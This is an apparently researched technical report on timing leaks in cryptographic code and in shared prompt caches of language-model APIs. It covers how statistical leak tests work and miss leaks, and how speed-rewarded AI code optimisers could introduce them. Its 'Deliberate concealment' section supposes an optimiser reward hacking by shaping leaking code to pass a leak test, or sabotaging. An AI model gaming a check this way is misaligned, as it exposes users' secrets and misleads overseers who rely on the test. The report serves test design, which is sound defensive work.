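# How optimised code can pass a statistical timing-leak test and still leak, and how to design tests that catch it

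## Timing leaks and why a speed-seeking optimiser may produce them

A program has a timing leak when its running time depends on a secret, such as a password or an encryption key, in a way an observer could measure. An observer can sometimes exploit the leak just by sending requests and timing the replies, or by running a second program on the same processor, without any advance in mathematics. Developers of cryptographic software defend against timing leaks mainly by writing code whose running time does not depend on secrets. One way they check this is with a leak test, a statistical test that times the program on chosen inputs and compares the times without looking at the code.

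That practice developed around code that people wrote and compilers translated. AI systems now rewrite code to make it faster, often in a loop that scores each attempt by its measured speed. In this report, such a system is called an optimiser, and each version of the code it submits is a candidate. Much of what protects code against timing leaks is extra computation that isn't needed to get the right answer, so removing it raises an optimiser's score.

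### A comparison that stops at the first wrong byte

Meusel (2026), in *TRUST THE MATH, FEAR THE COMPILER*, a talk by a maintainer of the cryptographic library Botan, starts from a password check. The natural way to write one is to compare the guess with the stored password byte by byte and give up at the first difference:

```
for i in range(n):
    if guess[i] != secret[i]:
        return False
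return True
```

In Meusel's illustration, the stored password is "fosdem26" and each step takes a millisecond. The guesses a, b, c, d and e all fail after 1 ms. The guess f fails after 2 ms, so the attacker learns that the password begins with f and moves on to the second character. Blindly guessing a password of eight lower-case letters and digits takes up to 36⁸ attempts, about 2.8 trillion, whereas guessing it one character at a time takes at most 8 × 36 = 288. On a real processor a step takes nanoseconds or less, so a real attacker has to repeat each guess many times and average the timings.

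The repair is to look at every byte whatever happens:

```
diff = 0
for i in range(n):
    diff |= guess[i] ^ secret[i]
return diff == 0
```

`^` gives zero only when two bytes are equal, and `|=` records any difference so far. The loop now runs *n* times for every guess.

This is a small case of what cryptographers call constant-time code. Under the usual rules, given in *Fun with flags* (Geimer and Maurice, 2025), a secret must not affect which way a branch goes or which memory address the program reads or writes. Addresses matter because processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called the cache, and the time a read takes depends on what is already there. A stricter version also keeps secrets out of instructions whose duration depends on the numbers they work on, such as division on some processors. Despite its name, constant-time code may take longer on a longer message,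 as long as its running time doesn't depend on the key.

A programmer obeys the first rule by computing both sides of a choice and selecting one with arithmetic. If `s` is a secret bit and `a` and `b` are the two results, then `b ^ (-s & (a ^ b))` equals `a` when `s` is 1 and `b` when `s` is 0, because `-s` is all ones when `s` is 1 and all zeros when `s` is 0. For a table lookup, the program reads every entry and masks out all but the requested one. A choice therefore takes two computations instead of one, and a lookup in a table of *N* entries takes *N* reads instead of one.

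Code can break a constant-time rule without leaking. Gerlach, Pietsch and Schwarz point out in *Do Compilers Break Constant-time Guarantees?* that lookups in a table small enough to stay in the cache may show no measurable difference in time. Developers follow the rules anyway, because attacks improve and a violation that is harmless on one processor may leak on another.

### Why tests of correct output miss it

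The two comparisons above return the same answer for every guess and every password, so no test that checks only answers can tell them apart, however many cases it includes. A compiler may likewise change anything about a program except its observable behaviour, which for this purpose does not include running time. Gerlach and colleagues conclude that only machine code, not C source, can be constant-time in any well-defined sense.

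Mbed TLS's security notice *Compiler-induced constant-time violations (CVE-2025-66442)* (March 2026) describes a timing leak that a compiler introduced into a widely used encryption library. The library's developers had written special code to reject malformed messages in constant time. Version 18 of the Clang compiler, targeting a 64-bit RISC-V processor with one optional optimisation switched on, turned that code into something "functionally equivalent, but not constant-time", so every functional test of the library would still have passed. An attacker who can submit messages and time their rejection precisely may be able to decrypt a message, though not to recover the key. The developers rate the severity as low, and Clang's default settings are not known to cause the problem.

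### How speed becomes a reward

Here, an optimiser submits candidate code to a harness, a program that feeds it inputs, checks its outputs and times it. The result becomes a reward, which either trains the optimiser or steers its next attempt. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (Chambon, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system, built at Meta for competitive-programming problems. A solution succeeded only if it was correct and at least as fast as the median human reference solution. The best reward designs raised a 32-billion-parameter model's success rate from 30.7% to 50.4%, while correctness stayed roughly the same.

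Simply rewarding shorter total running time reduced correctness by 2 to 4%, even though the harness was already checking correctness on every run. Much of the work went into designing rewards that give no credit to fast but wrong programs. The problems contain no secrets, so the reward does not include constant-time behaviour, and nothing prevents the optimiser from losing that property.

Some researchers have put security into the reward. Sijwali and Saha (2026), in *SecureCodeRL*, add a security score to a functional score, with weights on each. Their security score comes from Bandit, a scanner that looks for known insecure patterns in source code, and it found nothing to flag in their small evaluation. It does not time anything. For cryptographic code the obvious step is to add a leak test as a third check, so that the reward is

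R = c × ℓ × s,

where c is 1 if every output is correct and 0 otherwise, ℓ is 1 if the candidate passes the leak test and 0 otherwise, and s is a score for speed. A leaking candidate that gets ℓ = 1 is a miss. It can come about by accident, by selection or by deliberate concealment, and the evidence for these three routes is very uneven.

### Accident

Compilers provide the best evidence that optimisation produces leaks nobody intended. In an example from Meusel's talk, he repaired the password check by updating a true-or-false flag at every byte, with no early exit. At a high optimisation level, GCC 15.2 put the early exit back. Once the flag is false it can never become true again, so the compiled loop tests the flag and exits if it is false. Preventing this required replacing the flag with masks and using a fragment of inline assembly to hide their values from the compiler.

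Schneider, Lain and colleagues (2024), in *Breaking Bad*, measured how often this happens in libraries whose developers try hard to prevent it. They compiled eight cryptographic libraries with many versions of GCC and LLVM (the toolkit behind Clang), at seven optimisation levels, for six processor architectures. Of 6,608 planned binaries, 5,716 compiled. They ran up to eleven cryptographic routines from each binary in an emulator, eight times each, with different secret keys and all other randomness held fixed. Any difference in the sequence of jumps or memory addresses therefore had to come from the key. They filtered out, as well as they could, leaks already in the source.

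They found at least one secret-dependent branch in 429 binaries (7.5%) and at least one secret-dependent memory access in 368 (6.4%). Their total of 13,341 issues overstates the number of distinct flaws, because one flaw can turn up a hundred times in a single experiment. The affected libraries included HACL*, whose source code is formally proven to have no such dependence. LLVM matched HACL*'s mask arithmetic to a pattern, replaced it with an abstract "select" operation, and then turned the select into a branch on some processors and into a secret-dependent address on others. Results were better for the common x86-64 and 64-bit Arm processors than for RISC-V or MIPS, and better with older compilers than with newer ones.

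Gerlach and colleagues report a much higher rate, with violations in 93 of 127 algorithms, but they include leaks already present in the source code, such as those from lookup tables in the AES cipher. They found violations in 1,845 of 12,917 individual test cases, or 14%. Both studies mostly count rule violations rather than measured timing differences, so their results don't show how many of these binaries an attacker could exploit. Schneider and colleagues probably missed some violations because they ran each routine only eight times.

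To find which compiler passes caused the leaks, Geimer and Maurice compiled the same benchmarks with an older and a newer version of each compiler, traced the binaries on 16 random secrets, and matched each leak to a line of source. A handful of optimisation passes were responsible, and they interact. In one RSA routine from the BearSSL library, an LLVM pass moved a secret-dependent choice out of a loop and made it a branch. With that pass switched off, a second pass introduced a branch while converting the loop to vector instructions. With both off, a third replaced a safe conditional-move instruction with a jump, since the jump might save a memory read. Disabling all three restored constant-time code, and a similar set of flags did the same for GCC.

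The average slowdown was between 0.4% and 3.3%, depending on library and compiler, and it varied so much between operations that the authors do not consider it significant. This suggests that compilers gain very little speed by introducing leaks. An AI optimiser that rewrites the source can gain more. For example, replacing a scan of 256 table entries with one direct read saves 255 reads. Compiler flags do not protect against such a change, because they preserve constant-time source but cannot repair source that is no longer constant-time. The same limit applies to the constant-time selection functions described in Trail of Bits' *Introducing constant-time support for LLVM to protect cryptographic code* (2025), which keep a selection intact through every stage of compilation, but only if the candidate still calls them.

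An AI system may write a timing leak without noticing it. In one case from *QuArch* (2025), a benchmark on computer architecture, a leading model of the time examined a routine for finding duplicates and judged it safe. It had overlooked short-circuit evaluation, in which a program skips the second half of an "and" when the first half is false. That was one question put to one model, and models have improved a great deal since. What people measure when they use AI to speed up cryptography may be more telling. *Accelerating Post-Quantum Cryptography via LLM-Driven Hardware-Software Co-Design* (Liao, Adegbija and Lysecky, 2026) describes using a language model to generate circuits for the Falcon signature scheme, some of which ran up to 2.6 times faster than those from a conventional tool. The paper names constant-time execution as a requirement, but it reports speed, circuit area and power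 without any leak analysis. zkSecurity lists cache preloading, vector instructions and hand-tuned assembly among the strategies that worked best when it used AI to accelerate cryptographic code. Such changes are harmless on public data, but each one needs checking if the code handles secrets.

### Selection

An optimiser can select leaking code by accident, without any part of the process representing the leak or having it as a goal. The search produces thousands of candidates, keeps those that pass the leak test, and builds on the fastest of them, so one leaking candidate that passes by chance can be enough. Suppose a leaking candidate has a 5% chance of passing. If the optimiser submits 100 leaking candidates and the chances are independent, the probability that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or 99.4%. If leaking also makes a candidate faster, a leaking candidate that passes is likely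 to rank near the top and become the starting point for the next round.

Nobody seems to have published an experiment in which a speed-seeking optimiser introduces timing leaks, so the argument that one may do so rests on indirect evidence. Part of that evidence is that trivial edits can introduce or remove leaks. Schneider and colleagues took a piece of mask arithmetic that every compiler in their study had left intact and made harmless-looking changes to the source, such as moving the selection into its own function. Compilers then introduced secret dependences again. An optimiser makes edits like these constantly. For the same reason, *Efficient and Implementation-Hardened RBLWE on Commodity Cortex-M Microcontrollers* (2026), on an encryption scheme for small processors, includes the compiler, its options and the source revision in the scope of an audit, and requires a new audit when any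 of them changes. By that standard, every candidate the optimiser produces needs its own audit, even if its parent had a clean result.

Instructions to the model may not hold either. *SCAFFOLD-CEGIS* (2026) reports that when developers use a language model to improve a program's function or performance over many rounds, security requirements from the early rounds tend to get diluted or forgotten. This finding is about security in general, but it seems a constant-time requirement could easily be lost this way, since dropping it doesn't change the program's output.

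### Deliberate concealment

In the remaining route, the optimiser produces a leaking candidate and shapes it to pass the leak test. The most likely motive is the reward, since the leak makes the code faster but the optimiser is rewarded for that speed only if the code passes the test. This would be reward hacking, which means earning a high score by exploiting the scoring procedure instead of doing the task. The motive could also conceivably be sabotage, where the aim is to let somebody read the secret later.

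As of early December 2026, there appears to be no published case of an AI optimiser concealing a timing leak. The concern that one might do so deliberately is inferred from documented gaming of speed benchmarks, especially for code that runs on graphics processors. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, because a false speed measurement directly improves the optimiser's score, whereas hiding a leak helps only if the leak makes the code faster and a leak test would otherwise have rejected it. A tester should take the possibility seriously without assuming that it is common.

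Security researchers have long distinguished side channels from covert channels, which helps in deciding what to prepare for. *Time Protection* (Ge, Chothia and colleagues, 2018) defines a side channel as one where the sender is an unwitting victim whose normal operation leaks information to an attacker. In a covert channel, the sender cooperates with the receiver, which makes it the worst case for how much information can flow. *Prevention of Microarchitectural Covert Channels on an Open-Source 64-bit RISC-V Core* (Wistoff, Schneider and colleagues, 2020) reports a deliberate sender signalling through the data cache of a small processor at about 830 bits a second, enough to leak a 1,024-bit key in little more than a second.

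They also explain that they test against a deliberate sender because a defence that stops intentional leakage through a channel also stops accidental leakage through it. A defence that stops only accidental leakage may not stop intentional leakage. A test built for accidents can assume that a leak will appear on ordinary inputs, at whatever size the code happens to give it, and in the same way under test as in use. These assumptions are reasonable for a compiler, which has no information about the test, but not for a sender that adapts to it.

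An optimiser that seeks speed can adapt to a leak test as the sender in a covert channel would, though without intent and with no one waiting to receive the secret. A search that gets a pass or a fail after every attempt discards the code that fails, so it will drift towards whatever the test fails to catch. A test that serves as a reward therefore has to meet something close to the covert-channel standard, even without deliberate concealment.

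Leak tests have four weaknesses that matter under that standard. A test compares only the groups of inputs its designer chose, so it misses a leak that separates only other inputs. A leak that occurs on very few inputs may never occur during the test, or may barely change an average when it does. Padding (added delay meant to make running times look equal) or a coarse clock can hide a difference that an observer with a better measurement would still find. If a candidate behaves differently when the harness is running it, its times under test are poor evidence of its times in use.

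## Running a leak test and reading its verdict

*Dude, Is My Code Constant Time?* (Reparaz, Balasch and Verbauwhede, 2017) introduced dudect, a good test to start from. It is about 300 lines of C and needs no model of the processor. It runs the code many times on two kinds of input and checks whether one kind takes longer on average. Most later tests use the same approach with different statistics.

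### dudect step by step

The tester first chooses two classes of input. Usually one class repeats a single fixed value and the other uses fresh random values. CROCS, a security research group at Masaryk University, gives the example of an elliptic-curve routine that receives an all-zero key in one class and a random key in the other. If the running time doesn't depend on the key, the two classes should take the same time on average.

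According to Trail of Bits' *Dudect*, a guide to the tool, the harness prepares a batch of inputs before it times anything, and picks each input's class at random. Preparing inputs in advance keeps that work out of the timings. During a test, the processor warms up and changes its clock frequency, and other programs start and stop. If the harness ran all of one class and then all of the other, such a change would look like a leak. Random order makes it affect both classes about equally.

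The harness times each run by reading the processor's cycle counter before and after it. Some times are far too high because the operating system interrupted the run. These outliers are usually unrelated to the secret, but they can add enough noise to hide a small leak. dudect therefore crops the data by discarding every measurement above a cut-off. No single cut-off suits every leak, so dudect sets 100 from the first batch of measurements. The lowest keeps only the fastest 6.7% of runs and the highest keeps 99.9%. dudect compares the classes at each cut-off and also without cropping.

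Each comparison produces a t statistic, in the version due to the statistician Welch:

t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/n₁ + s₂²/n₂)

In this formula, m is the average time in a class, s is the standard deviation of the times and n is the number of measurements. The denominator is the standard error, the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce. Without a leak, t mostly stays between −2 and 2. A leak makes t grow with the square root of the number of measurements, because the difference in averages stays the same while the standard error shrinks.

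Reparaz and colleagues give example results in the tool's documentation. A byte comparison with an early exit reaches a t of 1,271 after 370,000 measurements. For an elliptic-curve routine with a planted leak, t rises from 0.4 after about 10,000 measurements to above 11 after about 20,000. For a constant-time comparison, t is still below 3 after 70 million. The documentation calls a leak very likely when t is above 5, but the tool reports one only once t reaches 10. If it finds no leak, it runs until the tester stops it, and the best verdict it gives is "maybe constant time".

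One example leaks on a 2019 MacBook when compiled without optimisation, but shows no leak in a few million measurements when compiled with it. This is the opposite of the usual concern that optimisation introduces leaks.

### How many measurements a leak needs

Suppose a leak makes one class slower by δ cycles on average, the noise in both classes has standard deviation σ, and the harness takes n measurements per class. The standard error is √(σ²/n + σ²/n), or σ√(2/n), so the expected t is δ/(σ√(2/n)). Setting this equal to the threshold T and solving for n gives

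n = 2σ²T²/δ².

With noise of 100 cycles and a leak of one cycle, reaching a threshold of 4.5 requires 405,000 measurements per class, and reaching a threshold of 10 requires 2 million. Halving the leak quadruples both numbers, and a leak that occurs on few inputs requires far more measurements.

It is easy to take this n for a sufficient number. In fact it makes the *expected* t equal to the threshold, and the actual t then falls below it about half the time, so the detection rate is only about 50%. To reach a higher rate, the expected t must clear the threshold by a margin z:

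n = 2σ²(T + z)²/δ²,

where z is 1.28 for a detection rate of 90% and 2.33 for 99%. In the example, 90% takes about 669,000 measurements per class at a threshold of 4.5, and about 2.5 million at 10.

The threshold of 4.5 comes from Test Vector Leakage Assessment (TVLA), which Goodwill, Jun and colleagues proposed in *A testing methodology for side-channel resistance validation* for measurements of a chip's power consumption. TVLA computes a separate t for every instant of the recording, often thousands, so each t needs a very small chance of a false alarm. At 4.5, that chance is about 7 in a million. To reduce false alarms further, a device fails only if t crosses the threshold at the same instant and in the same direction in two independent experiments.

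Each run gives only one running time, but dudect still makes about a hundred comparisons and repeats them after every batch. With so many comparisons, one is more likely to exceed the threshold by chance. A threshold of 10 makes this very unlikely, but catching the same leak half the time then takes almost five times as many measurements as with a threshold of 4.5.

### A standard that got both errors wrong

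Testers who follow a standard still need to do these calculations. ISO/IEC 17825, an international standard for testing cryptographic devices against side-channel attacks, adopted TVLA in its first edition in 2016. Whitnall and Oswald found in *A Critical Analysis of ISO 17825* that the standard handled both false alarms and misses badly.

It allowed each comparison a 5% chance of a false alarm, thousands of times the rate implied by TVLA's threshold. Even though a leak must appear twice at the same point to count, a device with no leak is more likely than not to fail when the recording has 600 or more points.

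The standard also fixed the number of measurements at 10,000 or 100,000, depending on the security level, without giving a detection rate. To learn what size of leak matters, Whitnall and Oswald attacked three real devices and found that the smallest leaks that revealed parts of the key were about 4% of the standard deviation of the noise. Detecting a leak of that size with a 5% chance each of a false positive and a false negative takes 32,487 measurements across both classes, so 10,000 is too few. Other researchers have broken protected hardware using up to 500 million measurements, which suggests that far smaller leaks are exploitable too. Detecting a leak of 0.1% of the standard deviation would take about 52 million measurements.

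They also warn against calculating the detection rate after the test from the difference it observed. This is circular, because it only restates the result. The leak size has to come from outside the test, ideally from the size of leak an attacker could use.

The second edition, ISO/IEC's *Testing methods for the mitigation of non-invasive attack classes against cryptographic modules* (2024), updates the test methods and makes more modest claims for them. Its new introduction states that they provide low to medium assurance, and cannot provide high assurance because the tester cannot look inside the device. An attacker with greater resources may still break a device that passed. Annex A sets the pass/fail metrics. Testers using the current edition should take error rates and sample sizes from there, and should not assume that the 2016 figures or the criticisms of them still apply.

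### Leaks that leave the average unchanged

A leak can change running times without changing their average. If one class always takes 40 microseconds and the other takes 10 or 70 with equal probability, both average 40 microseconds, but an observer can tell from a single run which class it belongs to.

One remedy is to compare more of the distribution. *With Great Power Come Great Side Channels* (Dunsche, Maehren et al., 2024) presents a test called RTLF that compares the nine deciles, the times below which 10%, 20% and so on up to 90% of the runs fall. To measure how much each decile varies by chance, RTLF draws two random samples from the *same* class and compares their deciles. It repeats this 10,000 times, which lets it estimate the noise without assuming that the times follow a bell curve, as they rarely do. RTLF reports a leak if any decile differs between the two classes by more than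 the noise explains, and for an overall false-alarm rate of 9%, it allows each decile a rate of 1%.

They compared tests on a local server with delays they controlled, running each test 1,000 times per case. The table shows how often three of the tests reported a leak with 30,000 measurements and with 500,000.

| Case | RTLF | dudect | Plain t test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal averages, one class alternating between two speeds | 100%, 100% | 100%, 100% | 69%, 83% |
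| Equal averages, small differences in a minority of runs | 59%, 100% | 0%, 98% | 41%, 56% |
| One class 5% slower | 100%, 100% | 99%, 100% | 14%, 99% |
| One class 1% slower | 23%, 98% | 0.2%, 51% | 44%, 32% |
| No difference (false alarms) | 6%, 3% | 0%, 0% | 31%, 9% |

The detection rates in the other rows should be read alongside the false alarm rates in the last row. With 30,000 measurements, the plain t test finds the 1% slowdown more often than RTLF does, but it also raises a false alarm on 31% of identical pairs, although it was set to allow at most 9%. dudect never raises a false alarm, but it misses small leaks as a result.

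*SILENT* (Dunsche, Erinola and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from largely the same group, says that dudect cannot detect a difference between two bell curves with the same average and different spreads. This criticism seems too strong for dudect as a whole. It is true of a single t test on the averages, but according to the 2024 paper, dudect runs 102 t tests, including one on the variance. Cropping also turns a difference in spread into a difference in averages, because among the fastest half of all runs, the class with the wider spread has the lower average. And dudect did find both equal-average leaks in the table, though the subtler one took 500,000 measurements. Dudect's high threshold is the more serious limitation.

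RTLF will miss a change that leaves all nine deciles where they were, such as one confined to the slowest 3% of runs, no matter how many measurements the harness takes.

### Measurements that influence each other

The formulas above treat measurements as independent. On a real machine, each run influences the next by leaving data in the cache and affecting the processor's temperature and clock frequency. When neighbouring measurements resemble each other, a thousand of them carry less information than a thousand independent ones. The formulas then make the standard error too small and t too large, which produces false alarms.

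The SILENT paper reports that every earlier test it tried raised too many false alarms in simulations with positively correlated data, though dudect was the least affected because of its threshold. It also describes a probable false alarm in practice. RTLF had reported a timing leak in Mbed TLS, but the researchers could not find any cause in the code, and the measurements were strongly correlated. The paper estimates that detecting a difference of the reported size through that noise would have taken over 13 million measurements, whereas the original study had collected 200,000 per type of message.

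Random interleaving gives more protection here than the simulations suggest, because the simulations used a separate series of correlated times for each class. If a coin toss decides the class of each run and the code has no leak, the class is unrelated to whatever else the machine is doing, so each measurement in a slow period is as likely to belong to one class as the other. This no longer holds if an input affects the timing of later runs, or if the harness behaves differently for the two classes.

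Kario (2025), in *Side-channel leakage verification using statistical approach*, ran into the second problem while timing a server over a network. The program sending the requests took slightly different times to send different classes of data, and this variation affected the server's measured response times. Kario solved this with a double-blind test, as in medicine. One program generates the inputs in random order and writes them to a file. A second, deliberately simple program reads the file and sends each input without any information about its class. The analysis matches times to classes only after the measurements are complete.

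Kario also compares each measurement from one class with a neighbouring measurement from the other, so that slow changes in the machine largely cancel out. The toolkit for this, tlsfuzzer, runs up to four statistical tests on the paired times and reports a difference if any test detects one, so its overall false-alarm rate can be up to four times the rate set for each test. With the double-blind setup, Kario could reliably measure differences of one clock cycle, less than a nanosecond, over an ordinary office network.

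The method found leaks that others had missed. One was in OpenSSL's RSA decryption, where the central calculation was constant-time but the code around it was not. Another was in OpenSSL's ECDSA signatures, which earlier academic research had judged secure. Both faults were outside the core routine, which is a good reason to time the whole operation.

### Deciding which differences to ignore

With enough measurements, any of these tests will eventually flag a difference too small for anyone to exploit, or one that comes from a slight bias in the harness. SILENT, the test in the 2025 paper, lets the tester set a negligible-leak threshold, Δ. It compares the classes at a chosen set of quantiles (deciles are one example) and reports a leak only if

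the largest value of (|difference| − Δ) / standard error

is above a limit that depends on the false-alarm rate the tester will accept. To allow for correlation, it estimates how long one measurement's influence lasts, and resamples the data in blocks of that length instead of one measurement at a time.

Subtracting Δ from the measured difference before dividing by the standard error controls the false-alarm rate. Suppose the tester instead runs an ordinary test and then disregards any leak with a measured size below Δ. If the true difference is exactly Δ, the measured difference is above Δ half the time, so the tester rejects half of such candidates whatever false-alarm rate the ordinary test was set to.

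Dunsche and colleagues tried SILENT on KyberSlash, a timing leak in the reference code for Kyber, a key-agreement method designed to resist quantum computers. The code divides a number that depends on the secret key. On some processors, when the compiler optimises for size, this becomes a division instruction that takes longer for some numbers than for others. An attacker can use the difference to reconstruct the entire private key. The researchers timed the code on a Raspberry Pi 2B with one key and two inputs, one chosen to cause a slow division and the other a fast one. The difference was about 20 cycles.

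To find out whether a tester could plan the number of measurements in advance, researchers estimated the noise from 300 initial measurements. They then calculated how many measurements they would need for a detection rate of 90%, with Δ at 5 cycles and a false-alarm rate of 10%. Planning for a leak of 20 cycles, its actual size, gave 785 measurements, but with that many the test detected the leak in only 68.9% of 1,000 data sets. Planning for a smaller leak of 15 cycles gave 1,826 measurements and a detection rate of 92.4%. Planning for 25 cycles gave 441 measurements and a detection rate of 44.2%.

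The shortfall at 20 cycles arose because some data sets were noisier than the initial sample. A tester can allow for this by taking a larger initial sample, or by planning for a leak somewhat smaller than the one that matters. The number of measurements needed also depends on how far the leak is above Δ, so raising Δ from 5 to 10 cycles increased the number planned for a 20-cycle leak from 785 to 1,683.

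In another run, with Δ set to 40 cycles, twice the size of the leak, SILENT still flagged the leak 11% of the time. In theory, the rate for a leak so far below the threshold should fall towards zero as the number of measurements grows. At 1,738 measurements, this guarantee was evidently still only approximate.

Choosing Δ means judging how small a timing difference an attacker can measure, and researchers disagree widely about this. One influential study put the limit for attacks over a local network at about 100 nanoseconds, whereas Kario's results suggest that a single clock cycle can be measurable. *tacet*, a newer testing tool for Rust, offers presets from 0.4 nanoseconds, for an attacker on the same hardware, to 50 microseconds, for one on the public internet. With Δ at 100 nanoseconds, SILENT passes code with the KyberSlash leak, which can reveal a whole private key. A low Δ also makes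 sense when an optimiser is writing the code, because the optimiser can use any leak below Δ that makes the code faster.

The five tests differ as follows.

| Test | What it compares | What it assumes | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| TVLA | Averages | Independent measurements, roughly bell-shaped noise | Equal averages with different spreads |
| dudect | Averages at many cut-offs, and variance | Independent measurements | Small leaks, because of its high threshold |
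| tlsfuzzer | Paired times | Pairs independent of one another | Equal averages with different spreads |
| RTLF | Nine deciles | Independent measurements | Changes that leave the deciles alone |
| SILENT | A chosen set of quantiles | Conditions that stay stable during the test | Differences below Δ or outside those quantiles |

### Making the candidate prove its case

All five tests limit false alarms, but their rate of misses depends on the amount of data. A candidate is presumed to have no leak, so it passes if the test is short or noisy. This is reasonable for a developer who doesn't want to spend days looking for a bug that isn't there. It works poorly for screening code from an optimiser, because a miss then does more harm than a false alarm and noisy timings make passing easier.

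Once the tester has chosen a Δ above zero, the test can instead assume that the difference is at least Δ and pass the candidate only if the data contradict this. For averages and a 5% risk of wrongly passing the candidate, the measured difference plus 1.64 standard errors must be less than Δ. The candidate now fails if there are too few measurements. Δ must be above zero because no amount of data can show that two averages are exactly equal.

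Kario's criterion for the absence of a leak has much the same effect. It requires the statistical test to find nothing, with a p-value above 10⁻⁵. (The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if there is no leak.) Measuring too little would make that condition easy to meet, so the criterion also requires the 95% confidence interval for the average difference to be narrower than one clock cycle. If it is wider, the tester has to collect more data. With noise of 1,000 cycles, an interval that narrow takes about 31 million measurements per class. Kario has used as many as 2 billion, and reports no false alarms in hundreds of tests.

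### What "passed" should say

A bare "passed" leaves out most of what a reader needs. If SILENT had passed the Kyber code with the settings that worked best, an accurate report would have been:

> We found no difference above 5 cycles between these two inputs, with this key, in this binary, on this Raspberry Pi 2B. With 1,826 measurements, the test detects a 20-cycle leak between them about 92% of the time.

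The detection rate applies to a leak of 20 cycles, not one just above Δ. By the planning formula, the same test would catch a 6-cycle leak only about 15% of the time. A tester who wants to claim that the difference is *below* 5 cycles has to test the hypothesis that it is at least 5 cycles and collect enough data to reject it.

A claim based on a leak test should name the machine and the two inputs tested. While fixing the ECDSA leak, Kario's team found further bugs on Arm, IBM Power and IBM Z processors that testing on x86-64 alone had missed. The KyberSlash researchers already had a description of their leak, so they could pick two inputs that it would affect differently, but someone testing a new candidate has to choose the input classes without that help.

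## Choosing inputs: leaks outside what the test covers

Collecting more measurements helps only if the two input classes take different times. If nothing in the test triggers the leak, the difference is exactly zero, and no number of measurements will reveal it. For example, code that leaks its key only on messages longer than any the harness sent will pass even after a month of testing.

A test can catch a leak only if it includes the conditions in which the leak occurs. A tester should consider at least seven kinds of condition.

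| Condition | What the test should include |
|---|---|
| The secret | Every value an attacker would want, such as one-time random numbers, decrypted messages and other users' requests, as well as the long-term key |
| Validity | Valid inputs, and each kind of malformed input that the program can reject |
| Size | The shortest and longest inputs allowed, and sizes on both sides of any point where the program switches method |
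| Order and stored state | Repeated requests, earlier requests from other users, full and empty caches |
| Surrounding code | The whole operation from request to reply, including error handling and logging |
| Build and machine | The compiler, options and processor that the deployed program will use |
| Other activity | An idle machine, a busy one, and one running other users' work |

A typical dudect test of a single function varies the key and holds all other conditions fixed. It can therefore miss leaks such as KyberSlash, which appears only with some compiler settings and processors. The Marvin attack is more instructive because it involves several of these conditions at once.

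### The Marvin attack

In 1998, Daniel Bleichenbacher discovered that error messages from servers using RSA encryption revealed whether a decrypted message had the right format. An attacker could decrypt a recorded message by sending the server many altered versions of it and noting the errors. Red Hat's *The Marvin Attack*, the web page for Kario's research, describes how much the same information still leaks through timing. The attack took a couple of hours against two Python libraries on a mid-range laptop. Against a vulnerable version of OpenSSL, it would take a few days from a machine on the same network switch.

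RSA decryption turns a ciphertext c into a message m = c^d mod N, where d is the private key. The exponentiation uses the key directly, so library developers take care to make it constant-time. They also "blind" it so an attacker can't predict its input. The library picks a random r and, instead of c, decrypts c·r^e, where e is the public exponent. The result is m·r, which the library multiplies by the inverse of r to recover m.

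In OpenSSL the exponentiation was constant-time, but this last step, called deblinding, was not. It used general-purpose routines for large numbers, whose timing can reveal a number's length, so a result that began with zeros took a slightly different time. An attacker who has recorded c can send c·s^e for many values of s. Each one decrypts to m·s mod N, and the timing suggests whether that number is unusually small, which rules out some values of m.

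Kario explains that the leak survived so long because earlier analysis concentrated on small routines in isolation. A leak test of the exponentiation alone would also have passed, correctly. Kario instead timed complete connections to a server, which included code that few people would have thought to examine. In GnuTLS, for example, the leak was in code that decided which error message to print if debugging was on. More than 35 other implementations were vulnerable. Red Hat names only two that passed, BearSSL and BoringSSL, and its results for each come from a single model of Intel processor.

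A test that times the whole operation also needs the right ciphertexts. Fewer than 1% of random ciphertexts decrypt to a number that begins with a zero byte, so the tester has to make such ciphertexts by encrypting numbers of chosen sizes with the public key. The BearSSL test compared 36 classes, with about 22 million measurements of each.

A fix, like a test, can miss a leak that lies outside the code it covers. The developers of the Python libraries M2Crypto and pyca/cryptography each tried to fix the problem in their own code, but later tests showed that neither fix worked, because the leak was in OpenSSL, which both libraries call. According to Red Hat's *Marvin Attack*, most applications that use OpenSSL have received only workarounds, and may still be vulnerable if a smart card or hardware security module does the decryption. Build options also affect whether a library is vulnerable.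 wolfSSL found that TLS connections were safe in its library's default configuration, which turns off the affected type of key exchange. It also found that an alternative RSA implementation, available as a build option, was not vulnerable.

### A cache shared between users

The Marvin attack depends on what the attacker sends, but in AI services a request's running time can also depend on what someone else sent a few minutes earlier.

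A language model processes a prompt as a series of tokens, which are short pieces of text, and computes intermediate results for each one. Each token's results depend only on that token and the ones before it, so if two prompts begin with the same text, the server can store the results for the shared opening and reuse them. The reply to the second prompt then starts sooner. If all users share this store, called a prefix cache, an attacker whose reply starts quickly can infer that somebody recently sent the same opening.

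An ordinary leak test can miss this leak or report one where there is none. If the tester restarts the server before each request, the cache is always empty and the test finds nothing. If the tester leaves the server running and uses dudect's usual classes, one fixed prompt and many random ones, the fixed prompt is in the cache after its first use, so the test reports a leak. But it would report the same leak for a server that gives each user a separate cache, where users can't learn anything about each other. The test needs two accounts because the leak depends on an earlier request from another user.

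Gu, Li and colleagues (2025) designed such a test in *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs*. A "victim" account sends a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then an "attacker" account sends one that matches only the first 95%. The attacker account also sends new prompts for comparison. The test collects 250 response times for each kind of attacker prompt, in random order, and compares the two distributions. They ran it with one user in both roles, then with two users in the same organisation, and finally with users in different organisations, to find out how widely each provider shared its cache.

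In September and October 2024, researchers detected caching at 8 of 17 providers, 7 of which shared a cache between unrelated users. At least five made changes after the researchers reported the problem. Small choices in the test's design affected the results. For two services that turn text into numerical vectors, the leak showed up only when the victim sent the prompt 25 times, probably because several servers with separate caches shared the work. When the prompts were short, or shared only a short opening, the test did no better than chance.

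Later work found the leak again in an outer layer, much as with Marvin. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks, which now keep a separate cache for each organisation. When two accounts contacted a provider directly, neither could detect the other's prompts. But OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, sends its users' requests under its own credentials by default, so a provider treats them all as coming from one organisation. Accounts that went through OpenRouter got cache hits on each other's prompts at all three providers. The hits stopped when users supplied their own credentials.

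The timing difference at Groq was not significant at Fahey's strict threshold. Fahey found the shared cache because Groq's replies include the number of tokens that came from the cache. A test that measured only time would have passed the service even though its replies revealed the same information.

### How much an attacker can learn

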